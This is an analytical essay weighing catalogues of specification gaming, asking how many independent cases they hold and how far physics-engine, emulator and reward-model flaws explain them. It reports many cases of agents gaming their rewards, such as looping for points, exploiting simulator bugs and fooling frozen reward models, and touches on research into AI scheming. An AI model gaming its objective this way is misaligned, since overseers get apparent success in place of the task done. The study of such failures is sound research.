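Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second sample. If half of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch probably contained about half the fish. The same method, called capture-recapture, gives an estimate of how many gaming cases exist beyond the catalogues. The master list is the first catch, with 62 entries. The second is the set of twelve reward hacking anecdotes from 2026, of which six were already on the master list:

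estimated total = 62 × 12 / 6 = 124

Taken at face value, an overlap of six in twelve means that the master list contains half of all findable cases. Even with perfect random sampling, that overlap would be compatible with any total from about 79 to 294 (95 percent confidence interval). The bigger problem is that the method assumes a fixed population in which every case is equally likely to enter the second sample, whether or not it was in the first. The estimate also depends heavily on which anecdotes are chosen.

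| Anecdotes taken from the 2026 catalogue | Already on the master list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 on reward hacking | 6 | 124 |
| The 6 of these from the public record | 5 | 74 |
| The 6 of these newly collected | 1 | 372 |
| The 9 of these with sources no later than 2021 | 6 | 93 |
| All 12, plus 5 gaming cases involving large models | 6 | 176 |

Fame explains the contrast between the second and third rows. Cases that researchers had already described in a blog post or paper were likely to appear in both catalogues, while stories that came from replies to the call were almost never in the master list. Famous cases inflate the overlap and make the total look too small. Shared compilers and contributors have the same effect, because a person who remembers a case from one list can propose it for the other.

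Other differences make the total look too large. Three of the twelve anecdotes have sources later than the newest entry on the master list, so the list couldn't have included them. Dharna and colleagues also wanted new stories, which gave them a reason to pass over cases that readers already knew.

The master list is also inconsistent about what counts as one case. The hide-and-seek game has a single row that describes four exploits, while the creatures that Sims evolved take up three rows.

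The figure of 124 is therefore not a usable estimate of how many cases exist. It covers at most the cases that had some chance of reaching these compilers. A failure that a company never disclosed could not enter either sample, so no calculation based on their overlap can count it. The comparison between the rows is more informative, and suggests that the master list covers well-publicized cases fairly thoroughly but has poor coverage of the stories that researchers tell one another.

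### Errors in retelling

Dharna and colleagues collected first-hand accounts partly because word-of-mouth stories are hard to verify. This reduces the risk of distortion, but mistakes remain. For example, they place CoastRunners, the most famous case, in the Arcade Learning Environment instead of Universe. This mistake doesn't affect the claim that the boat gamed its score, but it does affect any count of shared sources, because it adds a case to the Atari group that doesn't belong there.

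The catalogues also give opposite impressions of how often the hiders in the hide-and-seek game exploited endless running. In *Specification Gaming Examples* the behaviour is rare, but in the 2026 version it always won them the game. Both could be true of different stages of the project, since the 2026 account concerns early versions in which the playing area had no boundary.

The title of a case sometimes goes further than its description supports. PAIRED is a training method in which an adversary sets challenges for two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, and gets more reward when the antagonist outscores the protagonist. In a robotics experiment, the adversary seemed to tell the two apart and pushed the protagonist harder. Dharna and colleagues title this case "PAIRED Agents Learned to Collude", but they write that the researchers never fully worked out how the adversary distinguished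 the agents, and they mention deliberate help from the antagonist only as a possibility. The adversary did widen the score gap in an unwanted way, but the collusion is partly conjecture.

A few entries on the master list may not belong there. In the space game *Elite Dangerous*, computer-controlled ships began attacking players with extremely powerful weapons. The entry quotes an explanation that a networking problem had apparently let the ships merge the properties of different weapons. It doesn't show that an optimizer searched for this behaviour. Another entry says that an agent exploited a flaw in an emulator to make a key reappear in *Montezuma's Revenge*, then adds that this may be an intentional feature of the game. The list also has two entries about Eurisko that name different authors and years but cite the same magazine article.

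The extreme case is a story that nobody has traced to a documented experiment. A neural network was supposedly trained to spot tanks in photographs, but failed in use because it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. The weather happened to differ between the training photographs with tanks and those without. Writers have retold the story for decades with varying details. Branwen offers the cases on his list as alternatives to this story, which does not appear on the master list.

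Although a community can't make an optimizer find a bug, it can make up a report of one, as the tank story illustrates. Retelling such a report adds no evidence, however many people do it. This risk is greatest for old stories known only by hearsay. It is small for cases documented by a paper, code or a video, as most entries on the master list are.

### Anecdotes and researcher bias

Striking examples can mislead when enthusiasts collect them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers in the field recorded the feats that impressed them most, without asking how often such combinations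 of signs would occur by chance. They were also fond of the animals and stood to become famous if the results held up.

The psychologist Herb Terrace began with similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim. He then documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers so that he could analyse them statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, since the animals may have produced signs roughly at random until they got a treat. They urge researchers on scheming to rely less on anecdotes, use control conditions and state their theories clearly.

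Summerfield and colleagues challenge the evidence for scheming, not the catalogues of specification gaming. They cite a large literature on specification gaming as one reason to think that scheming is possible. This difference in treatment is reasonable, because anyone can see that a boat scored points without finishing the race, whereas whether a chimpanzee meant "water bird" as a phrase is a matter of interpretation. But a claim in a catalogue that an agent colluded or lied is a claim about strategy, and it needs the kind of control they ask for.

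Their warning about bias does apply to claims about frequency. The compilers are a small group who believe these stories matter for public safety and who asked their acquaintances for surprising ones. The resulting collection can be unrepresentative even if nobody exaggerated. Like the ape researchers' notebooks, the catalogues record the most impressive moments and omit the ordinary behaviour in between.

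A single sound anecdote can prove that gaming happens. It can also refute a universal claim, such as a designer's assurance that nobody can game a particular reward, and a control group adds little to that refutation. But to support a claim about how readily optimizers game their objectives, researchers would need something like Terrace's complete record. They would have to choose the tasks before knowing the results and report every run, including those in which nothing odd happened.

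## How many cases depend on a few physics simulators?

The catalogues give limited information about the software behind each case. Many of the best-known entries involve robots and creatures simulated with a physics engine, which is software that computes how bodies move and collide. If most of these entries used the same one or two engines, faults in those engines could explain them.

The master list doesn't fit that explanation well, because its exploits of simulated physics come from at least seven separately written programs. But these programs all approximate real physics, often in similar ways, so the entries are less varied than you would expect from the number of programs.

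### How a physics engine makes mistakes

A real ball moves continuously, but a physics engine calculates a simulated ball's position only at intervals called time steps, often a few milliseconds long. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, divide each step into three stages: detecting which bodies are touching, computing the forces between them, and updating every velocity and position. Errors can enter at each stage.

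The simplest way to update positions is Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant throughout a step of length h:

new position = old position + h × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration

In reality both change during the step, and the errors can add up. A weight bouncing on an ideal spring should keep the same energy, but Euler's method multiplies its energy by 1 + ω²h² at every step, where ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of one millisecond, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4 percent in energy each second. A weight that bounces ten times a second has about 51 times its starting energy after one second.

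Contact causes a different problem because the engine checks positions only at each step, so a fast-moving foot can be above the floor at one check and inside it at the next. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that simulators of this type can't avoid such overlaps without methods that are too slow for robotics. Engines can instead push the bodies apart with a correction that grows with the depth of the overlap.

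This correction can create energy. Suppose a foot of mass m hits a floor at speed v, and the floor resists like an undamped spring of stiffness k. If the engine detects the overlap only when the foot is already a distance d inside the floor, the foot has met no resistance and still has its kinetic energy of ½mv². The floor then pushes back as if compressed by d, which adds ½kd² of energy. The foot can travel as far as v × h into the floor during a time step h, so doubling the time step can quadruple the added energy.

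Finally, a computer stores each number in a fixed amount of space. A result too large for that space overflows, and in some number formats it rolls over. For example, a 16-bit counter goes from 65,535 back to 0.

### How optimizers exploited these mistakes

Karl Sims's simulated creatures exploited two of these flaws in 1994. When he bred them to swim, his simulator used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary movements. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so quickly that the method's errors accumulated and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he bred them to jump, they brought the corners of two of their body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

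These two entries come from the same programmer, simulator and research project, but they involve different faults. A better integration method would have stopped the twitching but left the faulty collision code in place. Like the two carbon failures, they are evidence against the explanation that a single mistake caused both cases, but little evidence against the explanation that the simulator was unusually crude.

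In 2013, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which made the steps long enough for the lowest cells to sink into the floor between checks. The simulator then pushed these cells out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and changed the rule for choosing the time step. The exploit depended on the robots' small size as well as their movement, so checking only the contact forces would have missed part of the cause.

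In 2019 a programmer who publishes as Code Bullet trained two-legged walkers in Box2D, a 2D physics engine. The walkers pushed one leg into the other and slid along the ground on what *Specification Gaming Examples* calls phantom forces. This looks like another case of an engine pushing overlapping bodies apart, although the entry doesn't identify the exact cause. The same catalogue describes a creature bred to stay near the ceiling, which used an engine bug to snap out of bounds. In the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine.

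### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek game shows why naming the engine is not enough to identify the flaw. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues ran the game in MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics and reinforcement learning, for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes all four exploits in its entry on the game to the physics simulation, but they have different origins.

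One is box surfing, which seekers learned after 380 million games. They climbed onto a box, grabbed it and rode it to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a crate can't drag it along like this, because any pull on the crate pushes back on the person. But the researchers' movement rule let agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they were off the ground. The engine applied the rule as written, and the same rule would probably allow surfing in any other engine.

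In another exploit, the hiders ran endlessly, which worked only because the game had no penalty for straying too far. The published version gives agents a reward of −10 if they go too far outside an 18-metre square.

Only the two ramp exploits clearly depended on how MuJoCo handled contact. Hiders used this to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues distinguish flaws in the design of the environment from inaccuracies in the physics, so counting the whole entry as a MuJoCo bug overstates the engine's role.

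### Overflow in two programs

In Robert Feldt's landing simulation, the overflow made the force zero when an aircraft's hook caught the braking cable. The simulation scored controllers partly on how little stress they put on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, and it counted zero force as no stress. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, and he could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm.

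The other catalogued overflow involves Half Cheetah, a simplified running body that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues rewarded it for forward velocity in MuJoCo, and it ended up spinning wildly. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes this to an overflow error but doesn't identify the calculation that failed, so the fault could lie in MuJoCo or in the way the task used it.

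The two cases are 23 years apart and come from unrelated programs, so they count as two separate pieces of evidence against the suggestion that one program was faulty. They are closer to a single piece of evidence against the suggestion that careless arithmetic causes this kind of gaming, because both depend on a computer's fixed-size storage for numbers.

### Sorting the master list by engine

On a generous count, 27 of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* use simulated physics. This count treats every robot arm as simulated and includes simulated football and the carbon energy model, but excludes emulated console games and machines that clearly operated in the real world. The table separates entries in which the optimizer exploited the simulation from those in which the flaw was elsewhere, usually in the score.

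| Program | Flaw in the simulation | Flaw elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's simulator | Twitching; clapping | Falling over |
| Cheney's soft-robot simulator | Sinking into the floor | |
| Feldt's landing simulator | Force overflow | |
| Carbon energy model | Atoms at one point | |
| Torque | Walking up walls | |
| Box2D | Overlapping legs | |
| MuJoCo | Hide-and-seek; Half Cheetah | |
| PyBullet | | Robot trapping a ball in its leg joint |
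| Unity | | Pancake thrown high in the air |
| Krcah's platform | | Pole vaulting |
| Learned models | Fireballs in *Doom*; model-based planner | |
| No engine named | Ceiling; wall sensor | Bicycle; block moving; Lego stacking; long legs; gripper; running gaits; robot hand; goal classifier; two football cases |

MuJoCo is the only general-purpose engine that the sources name for more than one entry. For many entries the sources don't name an engine, so it is hard to say how many cases used MuJoCo. Kaup, Wolff and colleagues complain in *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) that researchers in the field often don't describe their simulation software in detail. The block-moving and Lego-stacking entries probably also used MuJoCo, which was a common choice for such tasks.

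Leaving out the two learned models, 25 entries used a simulator that people wrote, and MuJoCo accounts for at most 12 of them, just under half. Twelve of the 25 name no engine, but two of those, the bicycle and one of the football cases, date from the 1990s, before MuJoCo's release in 2012. If the other ten all ran on MuJoCo, that would bring its total to 12.

But most of those ten don't depend on the engine. The agent in the Lego task was rewarded for raising the bottom face of a block, and learned to flip the block over instead of lifting it. Accurate physics would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in the score. Sharing an engine hardly makes entries like this less independent.

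The engine matters much more in the eleven entries where the flaw was in the simulation. MuJoCo accounts for at most four of them, and two have no named engine. Grouped by program, the eleven have an inverse Simpson number of 8.1 if those two came from separate programs, or 4.8 if both ran on MuJoCo. The lower figure is a substantial drop, but it still leaves several independent cases as evidence against one faulty program having produced them all.

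### How concentrated is the use of engines?

The spread of engines in the master list is surprising, because research use is quite concentrated. Kaup and colleagues counted the machine-learning publications that had cited each of nine engines or simulation tools by 6 September 2023.

| Engine or tool | Machine-learning publications |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 3,541 |
| Gazebo | 1,948 |
| PyBullet | more than 1,000 |
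| Webots | 548 |
| Unity | 528 |
| PhysX | 288 |
| Brax | 151 |
| ODE | 143 |
| Chrono | 104 |

MuJoCo received about 43 percent of these citations, and the top three tools received nearly 80 percent. By the inverse Simpson number, the nine tools are equivalent to about 3.8 equally popular ones. These figures are only a rough guide to use, since a paper can cite an engine without running it, or cite several. Gazebo's share also covers more than one engine, since users can switch between ODE, Bullet and others. The shares were already changing by 2023, when yearly mentions of Nvidia's Isaac software reached 286, up from 20 in 2021.

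Standard tasks concentrate research further. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepMind's tools for building tasks on MuJoCo, including a fixed set of benchmarks that many researchers share. Two groups that use the same benchmark work with the same simulated bodies and rewards, as well as the same physics engine.

Exploits of popular physics engines may be much more common than the catalogues suggest. Tassa and colleagues mention in passing that their interactive viewer is often critical when an agent finds an "exploit" in the physics. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the blog post on the hide-and-seek game, reports that agents "quite often" exploit the environment or the physics engine. These remarks are better evidence about frequency than the length of a catalogue, because they come from people describing their routine work. But both teams used MuJoCo, so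 the remarks do not show that exploits are equally common in other engines.

The age of the cases explains part of the contrast between the literature and the master list. Four of the nine simulation exploits whose program is known predate MuJoCo. Home-made simulators also probably contain more undiscovered bugs than an engine with thousands of users, which makes them more likely to produce a striking story. If new cases reflect the engines researchers use now, they will come from fewer engines than the old cases did, and each will add less independent evidence.

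### Separate code, similar approximations

*From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) notes that each physics engine has its own contact model and its own method of solving it. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, rigid contact should obey three rules. Surfaces push on each other only while they touch, friction can't exceed a fixed multiple of the force pressing them together, and friction opposes sliding as strongly as that limit allows. Satisfying all three at once is hard, so engines usually relax at least one.

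By default, Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART adjust one contact at a time and repeat until the errors are small enough. They also simplify the friction limit, which makes friction stronger in some directions than in others. RaiSim, an engine designed for robotics, keeps the first two rules but drops the third.

MuJoCo and another robotics engine, Drake, model contact with a method that is easier to solve but lets sliding surfaces push on each other across a gap. The gap equals the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed. For a box sliding at one metre per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a time step of ten milliseconds, the gap is five millimetres. The contact force can also add energy to a sliding body, which a real floor can't do. MuJoCo softens contacts as well, and *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) reports that researchers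 have seen unphysical behaviour during slipping as a result. No entry on the master list identifies these errors as the cause of an exploit, but a search for speed could amplify them.

Researchers could test how much an exploit depends on its engine by running the same task and reward in MuJoCo, Bullet and RaiSim. If the exploit disappeared when they changed the engine, it probably depended on the original engine's code or contact method, but if it survived in all three, it probably came from the task or from something the engines have in common.

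Some physics engines share code. Le Lidec and colleagues list a collision library called libccd as a component of MuJoCo, Drake, Bullet and ODE, so a bug in it could appear in engines that otherwise look independent. This hardly affects the master list, because of the seven programs in which an optimizer is known to have exploited the simulation, only MuJoCo is listed as using libccd, and neither of its entries attributes the exploit to the library.

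Shared approximations matter more than shared simulators. At least four of the eleven simulation exploits depend on how a program handles collisions or overlap: the clapping creatures, the soft robots, the Box2D walkers and the ramps in hide-and-seek. Two involve overflow, one integration error and one a missing rule in the carbon model. There is no detailed explanation for the other three, which involve the ceiling, the NERO walls and a wall-mounted sensor that stayed active without proper contact.

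Grouping the eleven cases by type of flaw instead of by program lowers the effective number to 4.8 if each of the three unexplained cases has a flaw found in no other case, or to 2.2 if all three are collision problems. This grouping treats a soft robot that shrinks its body to change the time step as a duplicate of a creature that claps its corners together, even though an engineer who fixed one flaw would still have to fix the other. But it is the more relevant grouping for someone who suspects that optimizers are mainly good at exploiting crude collision handling.

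### Simulators that a neural network learned

Some researchers train a neural network to predict what happens next in an environment, then let an agent practise inside those predictions instead of a hand-written simulator. There are no collision routines for a programmer to get wrong, but the predictions are never perfect.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber tried this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), with a task based on the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The agent scored one point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100, and had to average more than 750 over 100 attempts. In some attempts during early experiments, the agent moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all. In others, it made their fireballs vanish.

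Such a strategy fails in the real game. *World Models* (2018) explains that it usually takes the agent into situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the predictions are wrong. Models that always predict a single outcome are especially easy to exploit.

The master list also has an entry for planners, which use a learned model to compare possible actions before choosing one. It credits Mishra and colleagues (2017) with the observation that planners tend to choose plans that pass through the parts of the environment the model predicts least accurately. This entry describes a recurring problem instead of a particular incident, which makes it more informative about how planners tend to behave.

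Simple statistics explain why this happens. If a planner compares 1,000 plans, each worth 10 points, and its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 13.2 points on average. By choosing that plan, the planner selects the largest favourable error, even though it never looked for errors. The same selection happens when an evolutionary algorithm tries thousands of creatures in a hand-written engine. Behaviour that the engine overrates has an advantage over behaviour that it simulates correctly.

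This argument supports a general tendency without relying on the number of entries. It applies only when the errors are large enough, relative to the real differences between the options, to affect the choice. In the example, a plan truly worth 20 points would win easily, and the planner would be right to choose it.

### Which explanations survive

These cases come from too many programs for a fault in one engine to explain them all. Amateur programming can't explain them all either, because MuJoCo is a widely used research tool and the physicists who supplied the carbon model had tested it thoroughly. The exploits aren't peculiar to evolutionary algorithms, since the hide-and-seek agents and Half Cheetah were trained with reinforcement learning. Exploits also occurred in learned models, so they don't always require a bug that somebody wrote into the code.

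All of these cases leave open the possibility that simulation itself is the problem. Every simulator is wrong somewhere, and optimizers may game their objectives mainly because researchers train them in imperfect copies of the world. Finding exploits in more engines can't count against this explanation, but a case from outside simulation can. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported that an evolutionary algorithm, which was supposed to configure a physical circuit as an oscillator, had instead built a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Because the circuit was physical, the algorithm wasn't exploiting errors in a simulator.

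The choice of reward may also explain why free energy turns up so often in the catalogues. In six of the eleven simulation exploits, the optimizer was rewarded for speed, distance or height. Free energy helps with all three, so any flaw that supplies it will raise the score. A simulated robot that had to stand still would gain nothing from the same flaw. But a reward for movement isn't necessary for a simulation exploit, since the aircraft controllers, the carbon atoms and the hide-and-seek agents had quite different objectives.

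## How many cases depend on Atari and other emulated games?

An emulator is software that imitates the hardware of an old games console so that the console's games can run on a modern computer. Unlike a physics engine, it doesn't have to approximate the real world. A loophole in the rules of an emulated game is part of the task, so it counts against the explanation that optimizers game their objectives only because simulators are inaccurate.

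Fifteen of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* come from emulated consoles. Eleven involve Atari 2600 games, not counting the boat race, which OpenAI ran through Universe. They involve several kinds of failure, so one fault in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) can't explain them all. A shared research method explains the largest group better than the use of Atari games does.

### Why the game score became the reward

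The ALE, released in 2013, shows an agent the screen of an Atari game and lets it choose among 18 joystick actions. Researchers normally use changes in the game's score as the reward. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) attributes part of the ALE's appeal to the variety of its games, which include sports, shooters and mazes, and to the fact that they were designed for people. Researchers therefore know that a learnable solution exists, and they can compare agents with human players. By March 2022 the ALE had 2,295 citations, about 1.8 times as many as four rival benchmarks combined.

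Using the score also saved researchers from writing a separate reward for each game. They could train one algorithm on dozens of games with the same settings and measure its success by the same score it was trained on. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes these scores as well-specified "true" rewards.

Many researchers alter a game's score before using it to train an agent. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, explain that common training methods clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so a large reward counts no more than a small one. In *Bowling*, ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins over one at a time. This case, which is not on the master list, resulted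 from the researchers' change to the score rather than a flaw in the game.

The table sorts the eleven entries by what the agent exploited. The entries on pinball and *Road Runner* don't mention the ALE, but the ALE includes *Road Runner* and a game called *Video Pinball*.

| What the agent exploited | Entries |
|---|---|
| Points it could collect repeatedly | *Elevator Action*; *Qbert* cliff; pinball |
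| A bug, or apparent bug, in the game or emulator | *Qbert* million; *Montezuma's Revenge* key; *Montezuma's Revenge* treasure room |
| Dying early to avoid a later loss | *Road Runner* |
| Faults in a learned reward | *Hero*; *Montezuma's Revenge*; *Private Eye*; *Pong* |

### Points without progress

In *Elevator Action*, an agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar loops in *Bank Heist*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*, but the master list omits these. In *Bank Heist*, bonuses reappeared when the agent changed level, so it kept collecting the same bonus until time ran out.

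That makes five of the 61 games the team used that had such loops. Listing the other four would provide little independent evidence, because they come from the same paper and involve closely related algorithms and the same clipped rewards. The team suspected that clipping had made the *Kangaroo* loop worse, since the agent might earn no more for reaching the next level than for any other rewarded action.

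These loops are also doubtful cases of specification gaming. The boat in CoastRunners scored more by circling than it could have by finishing the course, but Toromanoff and colleagues call their loops sub-optimal, and the *Bank Heist* agent failed to reach a good score. An agent in such a loop may not have explored enough, and Krakovna meant the master list to exclude solutions that are merely poor. *Elevator Action* is therefore a weaker entry than its description suggests, unless one takes the clipped reward, not the score, as the objective.

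The *Qbert* cliff case is clearer. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, which at each step tested 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. One resulting agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life to replace the one it had lost. The agent did this repeatedly.

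Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't clip rewards, so clipping can't explain both *Elevator Action* and the *Qbert* cliff. The two cases also come from different teams and kinds of optimizer. But in both games, the player can score repeatedly from the same event.

The pinball agent, which Lapuschkin and colleagues described in 2019, also exploited a score of this kind. Without using the flippers, it moved the ball near a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table to roll the ball back and forth over the switch indefinitely. It nudged gently enough to avoid a tilt, the penalty for shaking the table too hard. Some people would call this skill, since human players nudge pinball tables too.

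*Road Runner* belongs in a separate category. The agent killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. This exploit required only that dying be a smaller loss than playing on, not a renewable source of points.

### Bugs in the game and bugs in the emulator

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also reported the other *Qbert* entry. An agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game failed to start the second round, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The team didn't know why. Only one of three training runs with the same settings reached such scores, and even that agent scored poorly in 22 of its 30 test games.

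Correcting the malfunction in *Qbert* would not have stopped the agent from luring enemies off the edge, so the two *Qbert* entries count as two cases against the suggestion that one flaw in the game was to blame. But both entries come from the same paper and used the same optimizer, so they are close to one case against the suggestion that this team's algorithm was unusual.

*Montezuma's Revenge* has three entries on the master list. One comes from *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced a search method that records the situations it reaches, returns to promising ones and explores from there with random actions. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote the paper and also worked on the 2018 and 2026 catalogues. The search found a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse". After a specific sequence of actions, the player can stay in the treasure room indefinitely and collect gems worth 1,000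 points each, instead of moving to the next level.

The paper reports how often the bug was used, which is unusual for a catalogued case. Of 100 runs, 57 completed the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. When the researchers gave the search information about the game's levels and made it favour the highest level reached so far, it spent less time exploiting the bug. These results come from one algorithm in one game, but they show that changing the search can reduce gaming even when the bug and the scoring stay the same.

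The second entry is the reappearing key, which the master list attributes to an emulator flaw, with a note that it may be intentional. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the key's return after a delay as normal behaviour. The paper also reports a previously undocumented bug in another room. If the agent touches a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The agent can then fetch the key again and repeat the process. This loop needs both the platform bug and the returning key, so it is not fully independent of the 2018 entry.

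Some faults are in the ALE itself. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes two in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The score rolls over when it passes one million, and the ALE records this as a reward of minus one million. The ALE version also prevents a player on their last life from advancing to the next level, which the original game allows. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same rollover in *Asterix*, *Video Pinball* and *Defender*. In *Battle Zone* the emulator sometimes got stuck, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game.

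None of these faults is on the master list, probably because none helps an agent score. The overflow in Robert Feldt's landing simulation earned a perfect score, whereas this one loses the agent a million points. Optimizers reinforce behaviour that triggers a bug if the bug raises the score and abandon it if the bug lowers the score, so a platform can have many bugs but few exploits.

A faulty emulator is a poor explanation for the Atari entries. At most three of the eleven involve a bug, and it is unclear whether the emulator caused any of them. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the one they report as an in-game bug, *Go-Explore* attributes the treasure room curse to *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the returning key may be a deliberate feature.

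### Rewards learned from comparisons

In the other four Atari entries, agents trained on a reward other than the game score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on the rewards this model predicted.

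The model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices more probable.

The comparisons cover only behaviour that has already appeared in clips. As the agent learns, it reaches new situations where the reward model may be wrong, and it can exploit any error that raises its predicted reward. The normal procedure corrects such errors by collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training.

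All four entries come from experiments that left out this correction. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting comparisons only at the start. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the volleys went on indefinitely. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents in nine games. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the predicted reward rose while the score collapsed. The models were rewarding agents for near misses, such as firing shots that barely missed a spider, seeming to reach for a key without taking it, or appearing to capture a suspect without doing so.

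Ibarz and colleagues found persistent gaming only when they stopped the feedback. With continuing feedback, performance sometimes dropped temporarily, especially when the comparisons contained errors. The four entries therefore show that agents can exploit a fixed reward model, but not that the full method usually fails.

Each paper has six authors, and three of them, Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, worked on both. But Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents with an algorithm that adjusts the agent's choices directly, while Ibarz and colleagues used one that estimates the value of each action. The four entries therefore count as about two cases when testing whether one learning algorithm was at fault, but closer to one when testing whether reward models are easy to fool once feedback stops.

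The three failures in the 2018 paper also overlap in that they occurred in the three games the team chose because they are hard to explore. The other six games came from earlier work. If the failures had been spread at random over the nine games, the chance of their falling on those three would have been 1 in 84. One likely reason is that successes are rare in these games, so the model had few examples from which to learn the difference between a success and a near miss.

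Ibarz and colleagues also used the game score differently, treating it as the real goal and the reward model as the proxy. Most of their comparisons came from a program that preferred the clip with more points. In the *Qbert* cliff case, the score was the proxy. If an agent in the Ibarz experiments had found the cliff loop, its high score would have counted as a success. The two groups of entries use the same platform but have different objectives, so one fault in the scoring can't explain both.

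The *Pong* failure has more in common with the three cases in the 2018 paper than with the robot hand from the 2017 project, which only seemed to grasp an object. In *Pong*, the model was wrong about behaviour that nobody had compared, so further comparisons would have corrected the agent. The human evaluators misjudged the robot hand because it blocked their view, and further comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the false grasp.

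### How much the Atari entries overlap

The eleven entries are equivalent to one independent case when grouped by platform, 3.5 when grouped by what the agent exploited, and 6.4 when grouped by source paper. These figures are inverse Simpson numbers.

The lowest figure, one, is appropriate only if the rival explanation would affect everything that runs on the ALE. For example, video games might be unusually easy to game because their designers expected players to want to finish them. Only cases outside video games, such as the robot vacuum cleaner and the image translator, can count against that explanation. A figure of one discounts the entries too heavily if the suspected cause is a faulty emulator or a careless team, since either would affect only some of them.

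### Do correlated scores mean correlated loopholes?

A study of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) appears to support counting the Atari cases as far fewer independent cases. To find out how few games were enough to predict an algorithm's median score, Aitchison and colleagues collected the published results of 62 algorithms, each covering at least 40 of 57 Atari games. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant random play and 100 meant human performance, took logarithms, and fitted linear models to every possible set of five games.

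The best set of five games was *Battle Zone*, *Double Dunk*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix* and *Qbert*. It predicted the median to within about 10 percent, with an R² of 0.984, where 1 means perfect prediction. *Name This Game* alone had an R² of 0.864. The five games explained 71.5 percent of the variance in log scores across the whole benchmark, and a set of ten explained 80 percent.

Scores in two games can rise together from one algorithm to the next even if the games' loopholes have nothing in common, so the correlations between scores don't establish that loopholes in 57 games are worth only five or ten independent cases. Algorithms that do well in one game tend to do well in others, and either better algorithms or longer training could produce that pattern. Aitchison and colleagues note that the number of frames used to train the leading algorithms grew more than a thousandfold in five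 years. A loophole, however, depends on details such as whether an enemy will follow the player off a ledge.

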